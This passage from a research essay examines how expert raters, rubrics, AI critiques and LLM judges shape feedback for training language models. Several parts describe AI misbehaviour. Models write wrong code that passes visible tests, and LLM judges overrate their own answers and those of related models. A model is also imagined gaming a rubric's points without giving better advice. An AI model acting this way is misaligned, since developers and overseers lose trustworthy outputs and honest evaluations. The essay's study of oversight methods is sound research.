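*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 40,000 comparisons that NVIDIA commissioned from over 6,400 raters. Raters needed a relevant degree for STEM answers, software engineering experience for code, and fluency in the language for answers in 13 languages other than English. The other 46% of the comparisons went to a general pool with lower entry requirements. Three to five people judged each pair on a six-step scale, and each gave a reason in a sentence or two. They could search the web but couldn't use a language model.

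The weighted kappa was 0.89, close to the 0.88 of NVIDIA's previous dataset. Much of this agreement probably comes from filtering. For each pair, the researchers kept the three ratings closest to one another, and they dropped the pair if even those three were more than two points apart. Suppose three of five raters prefer a polished answer by 2, 2 and 1 points, while the two who noticed a wrong constant in it prefer the other answer by 2 and 3. The filter removes the two correct ratings and leaves three that agree closely in favor of the flawed answer. The kappa scores also give no evidence that a degree helps, since kappa was 0.894 for the STEM raters and 0.896 for the general pool.

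Wang and colleagues then trained reward models on the comparisons and tested them on two sets of answer pairs with known right choices. RM-Bench includes sound answers alongside versions with planted errors, some of which change a single word. JudgeBench pairs correct and incorrect answers to questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

| Comparisons used for training | Number collected | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
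| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General pool | 18,638 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| STEM degree | 4,918 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| Software engineers | 8,857 | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| Fluent speakers of other languages | 8,063 | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| General, STEM and code together | 32,413 | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The best earlier reward models had scored 70.1% and 64.3%. Some of that improvement came from a newer base model, which scored 77.3% and 68.6% when trained on NVIDIA's previous dataset. The new comparisons therefore account for about five points on each test.

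Those five points are hard to credit to expertise. The model with the top RM-Bench score was trained on comparisons from raters chosen for their languages, who didn't need a scientific background. Training on the STEM comparisons worked about as well as training on four times as many general ones. This suggests that each STEM comparison was worth more, but a smaller set of general comparisons might have worked just as well. On JudgeBench's programming questions, the model trained on the engineers' comparisons chose the correct program only 55% of the time, compared with 60% for the model trained on the general pool's. The percentages fit a test of 42 questions, so the gap may be just two questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that their instructions were responsible, because they told the engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the test counts only correctness.

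None of these experiments isolates the effect of the raters' expertise, because the subsets also differ in size, prompts and instructions, and a different vendor supplied the language raters. A clean test would be to have both pools of raters rate the same STEM pairs, train one reward model on each set of ratings, and compare the two models on pairs with known domain errors.

Training on specialists' comparisons didn't stop the reward models from favoring long answers either. The model trained on general, STEM and code comparisons chose a short correct answer over a short flawed one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the flawed answer was long. For the model trained on comparisons in other languages, the rate fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Yet when Wang and colleagues used each reward model to train a language model, the one more affected by length raised the ArenaHard score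 from 62.4 to 87.0, while the other raised it only to 69.8. A language model usually grades ArenaHard, and it may also favor long answers.

The dataset also leaves out requests for medical, legal, financial and insurance advice, which raters had to flag and skip. These are among the fields where an unnoticed domain error could do the most harm.

### Instructions and screening

Changing what experts look for costs much less than finding better experts. For *Multimodal RewardBench*, a set of comparisons involving images, Meta's researchers recruited specialists in 30 academic subjects at $250 an hour. In pilot rounds, some of them marked answers down over doubtful points, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil when the photograph didn't show which. The researchers then told raters to concentrate on major errors and major omissions, which they defined as misreading the image,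 a clear flaw in the reasoning, or a clear gap in knowledge of the field.

This change raised the share of unanimous verdicts on correctness from 61% to 75%, and the share of unanimous preference judgements also rose, from 63% to 75%. Asking about omissions seems particularly useful, since a missing warning is among the hardest errors for a non-specialist to notice. But agreement can also rise because raters stop reporting small doubts, some of which may have been right, so the agreement figures don't show that the experts caught more mistakes.

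People described as experts vary widely in qualifications and pay. The graders in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) needed only a bachelor's degree in the subject of the documents they judged, and earned $35 an hour. The people who wrote tasks for *Xpertbench* (2026) had at least three years of practical experience, and first had to pass an exam in their field and a trial run of the work. An exam is a better check than self-reported expertise. James recommends that projects report raters' backgrounds, training and recruitment. Without these details, readers can't tell which kind of expert an agreement figure describes.

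Even well-qualified experts often disagree. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.50 on law and regulation and 0.35 on the arts. The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound for a model trained on these labels. That bound is too low if the labels are majority votes, because a model could learn to predict the majority better than any one expert does.

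### How expert criteria become a score

A rubric is a written list of criteria, each of which an answer meets or fails. Take the 78-year-old who can't sleep, and suppose a specialist in older patients writes this one:

- suggests changes to the evening routine: 3 points
- advises seeing a doctor if the problem continues: 2 points
- explains that sedating antihistamines can cause confusion and falls at this age: 5 points
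- recommends a sedating antihistamine: minus 6 points

An answer's score is its total points divided by the maximum possible, here 10. The answer that suggests a new routine and a visit to the doctor gets (3 + 2)/10 = 0.5. The answer that recommends an antihistamine and gives a dose gets −0.6.

The specialist has to identify the risk of falls only once, when writing the rubric. A generalist can then find the error by checking the answer for the drugs the rubric lists. The rubric raises the visible share D in the earlier arithmetic, but only for errors its writer foresaw. An answer that recommends an unsuitable sleeping pill missing from the list would lose no points.

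HealthBench in medicine and BigLaw Bench in law both use rubrics. BigLaw Bench, a private test from the legal AI company Harvey, awards points for structure, style and substance and deducts them for invented or irrelevant material. One group of lawyers wrote its rubrics and another reviewed them.

Applying a rubric also takes judgement. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) had experts decide whether answers on medical topics stated particular claims. Even on this narrow task, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.53, below both minimum levels the researchers had set in advance (0.667 and 0.80). It ranged from 0.75 on sepsis to 0.20 on immunology, though the immunology figure is based on only 16 claims. Experts may differ about how explicit a statement has to be before it counts. Breaking an answer into small questions therefore gives experts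 less scope to apply conflicting principles, but doesn't eliminate the problem.

### Rubrics and preferences from the same lawyers

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared rubric scoring with pairwise preference. They took 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, such as drafting questions for jurors or revising a clause in a client's favour, and asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an excellent, a good and an intermediate answer to each. The instructions set the level for six qualities, including depth, precision and completeness. Fifty-one practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, judged the answers. Each lawyer used the rubric on some tasks and chose between pairs of answers on others.

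| | Preferences | Rubrics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher-quality answer came out ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average correlation with the intended order | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Yang and colleagues valued most of the lawyers' time at $125 an hour. At that rate, a preference costs about $4 and a rubric score about $10, not including the cost of writing the rubric.

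Length explains much of the preferences' lead, because the better answers tended to be longer. To test its effect, Yang and colleagues reversed which answer was longer in 300 further pairs and had lawyers judge them. They estimate that about 66% of the preferences' advantage over chance goes with length. Removing that share of the advantage would lower the preferences' 66.9% to about 56%, close to the rubrics' 54%. This may overcorrect, since a legal answer that covers more edge cases has to be longer. The researchers also did not adjust the rubric scores for length, though these could favour long answers too, because long answers have more chances to meet a criterion.

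The speed of the lawyers' judgements is another reason for caution. Their median time was under two minutes, which leaves little time to check a citation, even though each lawyer compared three answers in pairs and so had already read both answers by the last comparison. Experts in a hurry can fall back on the same surface cues as generalists, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the lawyers may have relied on shortcuts such as favouring the longer answer.

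The rubrics, by contrast, failed because answers of different quality earned the same points on about three quarters of the criteria. A criterion such as "identifies the expiry date" separates a poor answer from a good one, but not a good answer from an excellent one if both contain the date. As models improve, rubric writers have to keep adding criteria that the best current answers still fail.

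None of this measures how well either method finds errors. Yang and colleagues defined quality by what they had told the model to aim for, and no one established which answers contained a serious mistake. Preference ratings might reflect depth better than rubric scores do and still not reflect a misapplied statute that rubric scores would show.

Developers can also use rubrics in training. A language model usually checks each answer against the criteria, and the resulting score replaces the reward model's output. Yang and colleagues cite reports that models trained this way follow instructions better than those trained with preference-based reward models, and that in medicine and science rubrics worked better than asking a judge for a single overall score. Much of this work assumes that rubrics a model derives from a reference answer are about as informative as those experts write. That may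 be true where the reference answer is clear, but lawyers often disagree about the right answer.

Training against a rubric risks overoptimisation, as training against any score does. A model could learn to mention falls in every answer about sleep, even to 25-year-olds, and earn the five points without giving better advice.

### Answers that a computer can check

For some questions, a program can check whether an answer is correct, either by comparing a final number with the answer key in mathematics or by running the model's code on tests in programming. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and its accuracy doesn't depend on what a rater can see. Wang and colleagues name mathematics, logical reasoning and competitive programming as fields where this works, and writing an engaging story as a task that still needs human feedback.

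A correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. For the knowledge and mathematics parts of *Multimodal RewardBench*, experts checked the steps in model answers that reached the right result and found flaws in about 40% of them. A reward based on the final answer would have given these flawed answers full marks. Many of the questions were multiple choice, where bad reasoning can lead to the right option by luck, and the models date from 2024, so the share may be lower now.

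A formal proof removes this problem because the model writes it in a language that a program can check, and the program rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from the previous ones. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant, since a valid proof of the wrong theorem also passes. Software tests are weaker than proofs because they cover only some inputs. Models have learned to write wrong code that passes the tests they can see, and some tests in SWE-bench Verified reject code that works.

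Law, most medical advice and most everyday writing have no such check. Yang and colleagues considered using the outcome of a court case to decide which of two briefs was better, but a strong brief can lose because the facts or the judge were against it. Parts of an answer may still be checkable, and developers can save expert time by automating those checks. For example, a program can confirm that a cited statute exists, though a lawyer still has to judge whether it applies.

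### What companies pay for expertise

In September 2025 xAI dismissed at least 500 of the 1,500 people who labelled data for its chatbot Grok. According to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*, the company had asked staff the night before to take tests in subjects such as coding, finance and medicine. It told those dismissed by email that it would "no longer need most generalist AI tutor positions". xAI also announced that it would immediately expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold, though its website listed only 13 open tutor roles at the time. Pay for tutors ranged from $45 to $100 an hour.

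Much of the demand for experts runs through intermediaries. Mercor, one of the largest, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $133 per person, so most of them must work only an hour or two a day on average. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report on the trade, gives these hourly rates, which come from Mercor itself:

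| Work | Pay per hour |
| --- | --- |
| Simple tasks | $12–25 |
| Average AI trainer, across the industry | $31 |
| Lawyers at Mercor | $60–150 |
| Average at Mercor | $111 |
| Doctors at Mercor | $110–250 |

Developers pay more than this. About two thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors, according to a report by The Information relayed in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). At that ratio, an hour for which a contractor is paid $111 costs the client roughly $165.

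In the worked example, experts could see the error in 81.5% of the stronger model's pairs, and generalists in 18%. By the 1/D² rule, one expert rating is worth about 20 generalist ratings. An hour of an expert's time costs 3.6 times as much ($111 against $31), so experts would be cheaper even if they took five times as long over each pair. For the weak model, the shares are 92% and 74%, so one expert rating is worth only 1.5 generalist ratings, and generalists are cheaper. The percentages are invented, but they show how a developer could rationally switch from generalists to experts as its models improve.

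Wang and colleagues take the hiring of specialists by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as a sign that human expert data remains valuable. That is reasonable, since these companies could use their own models instead. But the hiring shows only that the companies expect specialists to be useful. It doesn't establish that they switched because generalists miss errors, since they could have several other reasons.

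Much of the work annotators do isn't preference rating. xAI's generalists also annotated videos and did writing assignments. Mercor's experts write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems that are hard enough to make a model fail, and then correct its answer. A company may want doctors for that work whether or not generalists can rate the answers.

Generalists may also have lost work because machines could do it more cheaply. The Decoder describes AI systems as gradually taking over low-cost mass annotation. A company could have replaced generalists for this reason even if it thought their ratings were perfectly accurate. Some researchers also expect simulated software environments, in which a model learns by completing tasks, to replace part of human feedback. 茄子 reports that in July 2026 Mercor bought a company that designs these environments.

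High pay is no better as evidence, since dermatologists earn up to $250 an hour at Mercor largely because they earn well elsewhere. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that poets can earn up to $150 an hour for improving a model's sense of poetic structure and emotional expression, work that offers few factual errors to catch. The same article describes a former video-editing student who captions clips and rates generated videos for up to $45 an hour, so even Mercor still pays for some judgements that need little specialist knowledge.

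The shift is compatible with the proposed mechanism but adds little support for it until one of these companies publishes how often each group chooses the answer with the error.

### Where generalists remain the right raters

A specialist isn't the best judge of everything in an answer. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers use raters in three roles without saying which. As an extension of the developer, raters apply its standards to cases it has no time to judge. As sources of evidence, they tell the developer something it doesn't know about the world or about what people think. As an authority, they settle a question on behalf of the public, and the developer accepts the result even if it disagrees.

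Coyne applies these roles to four kinds of question:

| Question about an answer | Role of the raters | Who should judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the medication dose correct? | Evidence about facts | People who know the field |
| Are these song lyrics offensive? | Evidence about public opinion | A representative group |
| Should the tone be excited or neutral? | Extension of the developer | People who can apply its preferences |
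| Should a chatbot take a side on a political controversy? | Authority | A random, representative group |

Only the first of these needs training in a field. Doctors have no special authority on what the public finds offensive, and a panel made up entirely of doctors would represent the public badly. The clarity of an explanation likewise depends on whether patients can follow it, and a specialist may fill a gap in it without noticing.

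How to check raters also depends on their role. High agreement is a reasonable sign of quality when they are judging whether a dose is correct. Coyne argues that a developer shouldn't use agreement as a test when raters represent the public, because people who disagree may be reporting their views correctly. Removing outliers would then delete the information the developer wanted.

Generalist annotators don't necessarily represent the public. OpenAI chose InstructGPT's contractors partly for agreement with its own researchers, and Coyne classes that project as extension. Leaderboard visitors choose to take part, so they don't qualify as representatives of the public either.

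Coyne's main recommendation is to split a rating into its parts and collect each part from suitable people. NVIDIA's guidelines come close to this, since they had raters score each answer separately for correctness, clarity, complexity of language and length before giving an overall judgement. A developer could have specialists rate correctness and ordinary readers rate clarity, which would also save the specialists' expensive time. Another way to save that time, described in *Thomson*, an account of a model for legal and tax work, is to direct experts to subjects that the existing training data barely cover.

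Someone must still decide how much each part counts. If specialists find a small mistake in the answer that readers understand best, neither group's ratings determine which answer should be preferred. Coyne leaves this question open, but points out that asking for a single overall preference doesn't avoid the problem, because each rater then weighs the parts without saying how.

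## AI critiques and AI judges as substitutes

Even if specialists rated only correctness, a developer couldn't afford to have them check every answer. A language model can bring knowledge of a field into ratings more cheaply, either by writing critiques that point out possible errors and leave the decision to a human rater, or by replacing the rater as an LLM judge.

### From finding an error to checking a claim

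If an answer recommends a sedating antihistamine to a 78-year-old, a generalist reading it without help has to suspect that the choice of drug is the problem and then think of the right search. If a critique points out the risk of falls, the generalist has a single claim to check, which a search would confirm in a minute or two.

Let c be the chance that the critique names an error the rater would have missed, and v the chance that the rater then accepts the point. The visible share becomes

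D with critiques = D + (1 − D) × c × v

For the stronger model in the worked example, D is 0.18. If c is 0.6 and v is 0.7 (invented numbers), D rises to 0.52, and rater accuracy rises from 0.59 to 0.76 if raters guess on the remaining pairs. If raters also believe a false criticism of the sound answer in a fifth of those remaining pairs, accuracy falls to 0.71.

AI critiques help generalist annotators less when the annotators can't verify them. A generalist can check a critique about a drug's side effects by looking them up, but may be no better at judging a critique that says a statute doesn't apply than at judging the original answer.

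### Trials of critiques

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested critiques on summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Some summary writers deliberately included a subtle flaw and recorded what it was. Other labelers then looked for flaws, either alone or with eight model-written critiques.

Labelers found the intended flaw in misleading summaries 45% of the time with AI critiques and 27% without, so the critiques helped them find about a quarter of the flaws they would otherwise have missed. The critiques didn't seem to make labelers careless, since the writers of the summaries considered 71% of labelers' criticisms valid when labelers had critiques and 73% when they didn't.

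All the evidence was in the text, so a patient reader could have found these flaws without specialist knowledge. The trial shows that critiques help people find flaws faster, but not that they make up for missing expertise. Saunders and colleagues had also tried critiques in a task where people compared answers, which is closer to preference rating, but found that task harder to work with. Their models seemed able to recognise some flawed answers without being able to say what was wrong, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models.

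Two years later, OpenAI tried the idea on programs written by ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained on human ratings of critiques. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and recorded each one. When they then rated critiques of that code, they knew at least one bug that a good critique should mention.

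CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers came from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data, had a median of five years' experience with Python, and spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers missed bugs mainly because they made fewer comments, but also because they sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved.

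For naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. This comparison may favour people slightly, since a human rater had already caught all of these bugs.

CriticGPT raised many more false alarms than people did, including bugs that didn't exist. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more spurious ones. When reviewers edited CriticGPT's critiques, they covered about as many serious problems as the model alone, with fewer false alarms, though still more than unaided reviewers. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60% of the time, a modest advantage.

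The test closest to ordinary rating used ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which didn't involve code. When CriticGPT flagged a possible problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received similarly poor ratings.

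The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised. The critiques may also have led some reviewers to give lower ratings. Still, first raters had probably missed a fair number of real problems. Reviewers found no serious problem in the other 76%, so anyone who accepted every critique would have marked down many sound answers.

Both critics are obsolete, and current models should catch more. But v also depends on the person checking, so it may not have risen as fast as c. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether critique-assisted ratings produce better models. They warn that critics may introduce consistent new biases into the ratings, which could make training worse even if raters catch more bugs.

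### Testing non-experts who have a model's help

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a general way to test such help, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model has more knowledge than typical people but less than experts. Non-experts use or supervise the model on that task without help from the experts, who only score the result at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no clinical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model trained on both good research and nonsense.

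The test suits the problem of unseen errors because the non-experts stand in for generalist raters, while experts can still identify what the non-experts missed. If a method works here, developers have some reason to trust it where no expert is available.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version, with answer keys in place of experts. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, or from QuALITY, the reading test. On QuALITY they had five minutes for a story of about 5,000 words. They could freely question an unreliable chatbot. With its help they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone, and up to 36 points higher than they had scored without it.

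In a small study by Bowman and colleagues, people who combined their own judgement with the model's knowledge did better than either alone. Each task had five participants, and the researchers excluded one from each because that person did too well unaided (84% on MMLU, against 57% for the others). The design requires people who know less than the model, but the exclusion leaves only four participants per task. The tasks were also multiple choice, and picking a listed option is easier than noticing a mistake in a long answer.

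*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applied the design to software. Non-experts describe the program they want in ordinary language, and an expert who did not help produce the result evaluates it.

For preference ratings, the most informative test would have generalists rate response pairs containing planted domain errors, with critiques shown for only some of the pairs. The difference in rater accuracy would show how much the critiques help, net of the harm from false alarms.

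### Raters who adopt the model's suggestion

People can also accept a model's suggestion without examining it closely. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara studied this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) with 410 crowdworkers, most of whom labelled quotations from community discussions in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination. Workers chose from 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family. Some saw labels suggested by GPT-4, and others saw none.

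Without suggestions, a majority of five workers chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 would have given. That share rose to between 81% and 87% when workers saw suggestions, depending on how the screen displayed them. Workers who saw suggestions were more confident but no faster. They failed the study's basic comprehension checks about as often as workers who did not, so inattention is unlikely to explain the higher agreement.

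GPT-4's suggested labels changed the apparent findings. Without help, workers found four quotations in which people based their vaccine decision on data, but they found 19 when they could see the suggestions.

Showing workers GPT-4's suggested labels also made the model look more accurate. Schroeder and colleagues compared its labels with the workers' majority labels using F1, a measure of overlap that is 1 for a perfect match. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against workers who hadn't seen them and 0.79 against workers who had. A developer who uses assisted ratings as an answer key may therefore mistake the effect of the assistance for an improvement in the model.

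These were subjective tasks, so the workers who followed GPT-4 weren't necessarily wrong. Experts might also resist suggestions more often. And unlike a suggested label, which comes with no reasons, a critique makes a claim that the rater can check. But the result is another reason to distrust agreement as a measure of quality, because raters who all see the same critique may agree because of it, whether or not it is right.

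### LLM judges compared with physicians

Replacing human raters with an AI judge avoids this influence, but the judge then has to be right on its own. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender et al., 2026) compared nine LLM judges with ten physicians. The questions came from flashcards for German medical students, and each question had one missing term. Five language models supplied the missing terms, and the physicians and judges marked each answer correct or incorrect, or abstained.

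The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the panel almost as closely as individual physicians did. Its kappa with the panel's majority verdict was 0.694, while individual physicians averaged 0.709 with the majority of the other nine. The remaining judges' kappas ranged from 0.616 down to 0.327. Most were small models set to do little or no reasoning, so larger ones may do better.

Four of the five models that graded their own answers overrated them, marking them correct 8 to 16 percentage points more often than judges from other model families did. That difference could reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores.

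The judges also rarely abstained. The typical physician abstained on about 3% of answers to the easiest questions and 14% of answers to the hardest, while the two judges closest to the physicians never did. When a physician abstains, the developer knows to ask someone else, but the developer can't tell a judge's confident mistake from any other verdict. Philipp and colleagues add that frequent abstention would help only if a judge abstained on the answers it was likely to get wrong.

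*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka et al., 2026) found a wider gap on open-ended questions. Its judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had a kappa of 0.649 with medical experts after the researchers removed one expert who disagreed with the rest. The judge passed 270 of 743 answers, while the experts passed 220.

These figures imply that the judge and the experts disagreed about roughly 116 answers. The judge passed about 83 that the experts failed, and failed about 33 that the experts passed. So the experts had rejected around three in ten of the answers that the judge accepted, which a kappa of 0.649 doesn't show.

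A senior physician reviewed 74 of the disagreements. Some answers contained the expected information but added something wrong, and others used medical terms that don't exist. Both the judge and the experts could see a reference answer, which was recorded as correct. Lasik and colleagues conclude that the judge relied more on overlap with this reference and often missed errors elsewhere in the text. A developer would particularly want an expert to catch those errors.

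### LLM judges in finance and law

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave models the guidelines that experts had followed when labelling five datasets in finance, law and biomedicine. Four models without extended reasoning matched the experts' labels 64% to 69% of the time on average. Their agreement was 84% to 87% when recognising clauses in contracts, but only 43% to 47% when identifying the function of a passage in a court decision. Two reasoning models were seldom significantly better.

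All six models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current judges. The comparison also treats the experts' agreed labels as perfect, though a single expert would probably not have matched all of them either. The study included no generalists to compare with the models.

In the same study, three models also discussed their labels for up to two rounds. Accuracy improved, and the models ended up agreeing almost perfectly, including on some wrong labels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its first answer, even when another model had the right one.

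### Why a judge needs a reference answer

The medical judges had a large advantage because they saw a reference answer. If the reference is "vitamin K" and the answer being judged is "phylloquinone", the judge only has to recognize that they are the same substance. Without the reference, the judge has to answer the question on its own by identifying which vitamin blood clotting requires.

Suppose a judge can solve 80% of the questions in a test. It grades answers correctly 95% of the time on the questions it can solve and 55% of the time on the rest, so its overall accuracy is 87%. But a strong model may make most of its errors on the questions the judge can't solve, where the judge's grading is little better than guessing.

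*No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025) found that AI judges graded answers much less reliably when they couldn't answer the question themselves, even if their overall agreement with people looked high. A weak judge given good reference answers written by people could outperform a stronger judge given reference answers generated by a model.

Like a rubric, a reference answer still requires an expert. It also works best for short answers with one correct form, and the Polish study shows that a judge can match an answer to the reference and overlook a mistake beside it.

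### Errors that judge and model share

A judge's overall accuracy also doesn't show whether it makes the same mistakes as the model it grades. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and the judge would also get 100 wrong if it answered them. If their errors are unrelated, about 10 fall on the same questions. If both learned from similar text and picked up the same misconceptions, the overlap might be 60. A judge that accepts whatever matches its own belief would then approve 60 wrong answers instead of at most about 10, even though its accuracy is the same in both cases.

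In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, and that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models improve. This fits the German study, whose judges overrated their own answers and, in five of six comparisons, those of a different model from their own family.

Using a judge from another company should therefore help, but less so if all developers' models are converging. Combining judges barely helped in the German study, where the best panel of five improved on Gemini 3 Flash by only 0.001 in kappa, even though the researchers chose and measured the panel on the same questions.

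### Does this only move the blind spot?

Critics of LLM judges can argue that replacing a generalist with a model merely exchanges one set of unseen errors for another. The usual reply is that a judge only needs to be better than the rater the developer would otherwise use, often a hurried generalist.

The reply has merit. In the worked example, generalists are right 59% of the time. An AI judge that detects the error in 60% of pairs and picks at random on the rest would be right 80% of the time. Even if it preferred the flawed answer in four out of five of the remaining pairs, it would still be right 68% of the time.

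However, the reply is stronger for ranking models than for training them, because consistent bias harms training more than guessing does. If this judge's preference for flawed answers follows a pattern that a reward model can learn, training could make those errors more common, even though the judge is more accurate on average than the people it replaced. Generalists can share a bias too, but they at least bring different knowledge, while every copy of a judge has the same gaps.

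The developer needs to know how many mistakes the judge still makes and whether they follow a pattern. If they look random, a judge that beats the available raters is an improvement. But if the judge tends to favour one kind of flawed answer, the developer should keep that kind of question for people who can see the flaw. An LLM judge agreed more closely with near-experts than with deep experts, which suggests checking specialised questions first.

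### What spot checks by experts can establish

Expert spot checks can measure how often a judge is wrong on a given kind of answer. The sample has to be random and include answers the judge passed easily, because shared errors go unflagged. The experts should also give their verdicts before seeing the judge's, or they may follow its suggestions as the crowdworkers did.

If experts examine 300 answers that the judge passed and find no serious error, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the answers it passes contain a serious error that experts would notice. If experts notice only four out of five serious errors, the upper limit on answers with any serious error rises to about 1.25%. A sample of this size can easily miss rare dangers. If one answer in 1,000 gives a lethal dose, there is only a 26% chance that the 300 include one.

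Experts' verdicts can also correct an average score. In the Polish study, experts accepted about 69% of the answers that the judge passed and 7% of those it failed. If the judge passes 500 of 1,000 answers from a similar model, a better estimate of the correct answers is 500 × 0.69 + 500 × 0.07, or 380. This correction can make a leaderboard more accurate, but it doesn't show which of the 500 passes are wrong, so the individual ratings used in training keep their errors.

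The correction holds only while the answers resemble the ones that the experts checked. Training a model against the judge changes the model's answers and tends to favour whatever the judge overrates, so a developer has to repeat the check on the new model's answers. Philipp and colleagues likewise recommend validating periodically against physicians' labels and choosing judges independently of the models they grade.
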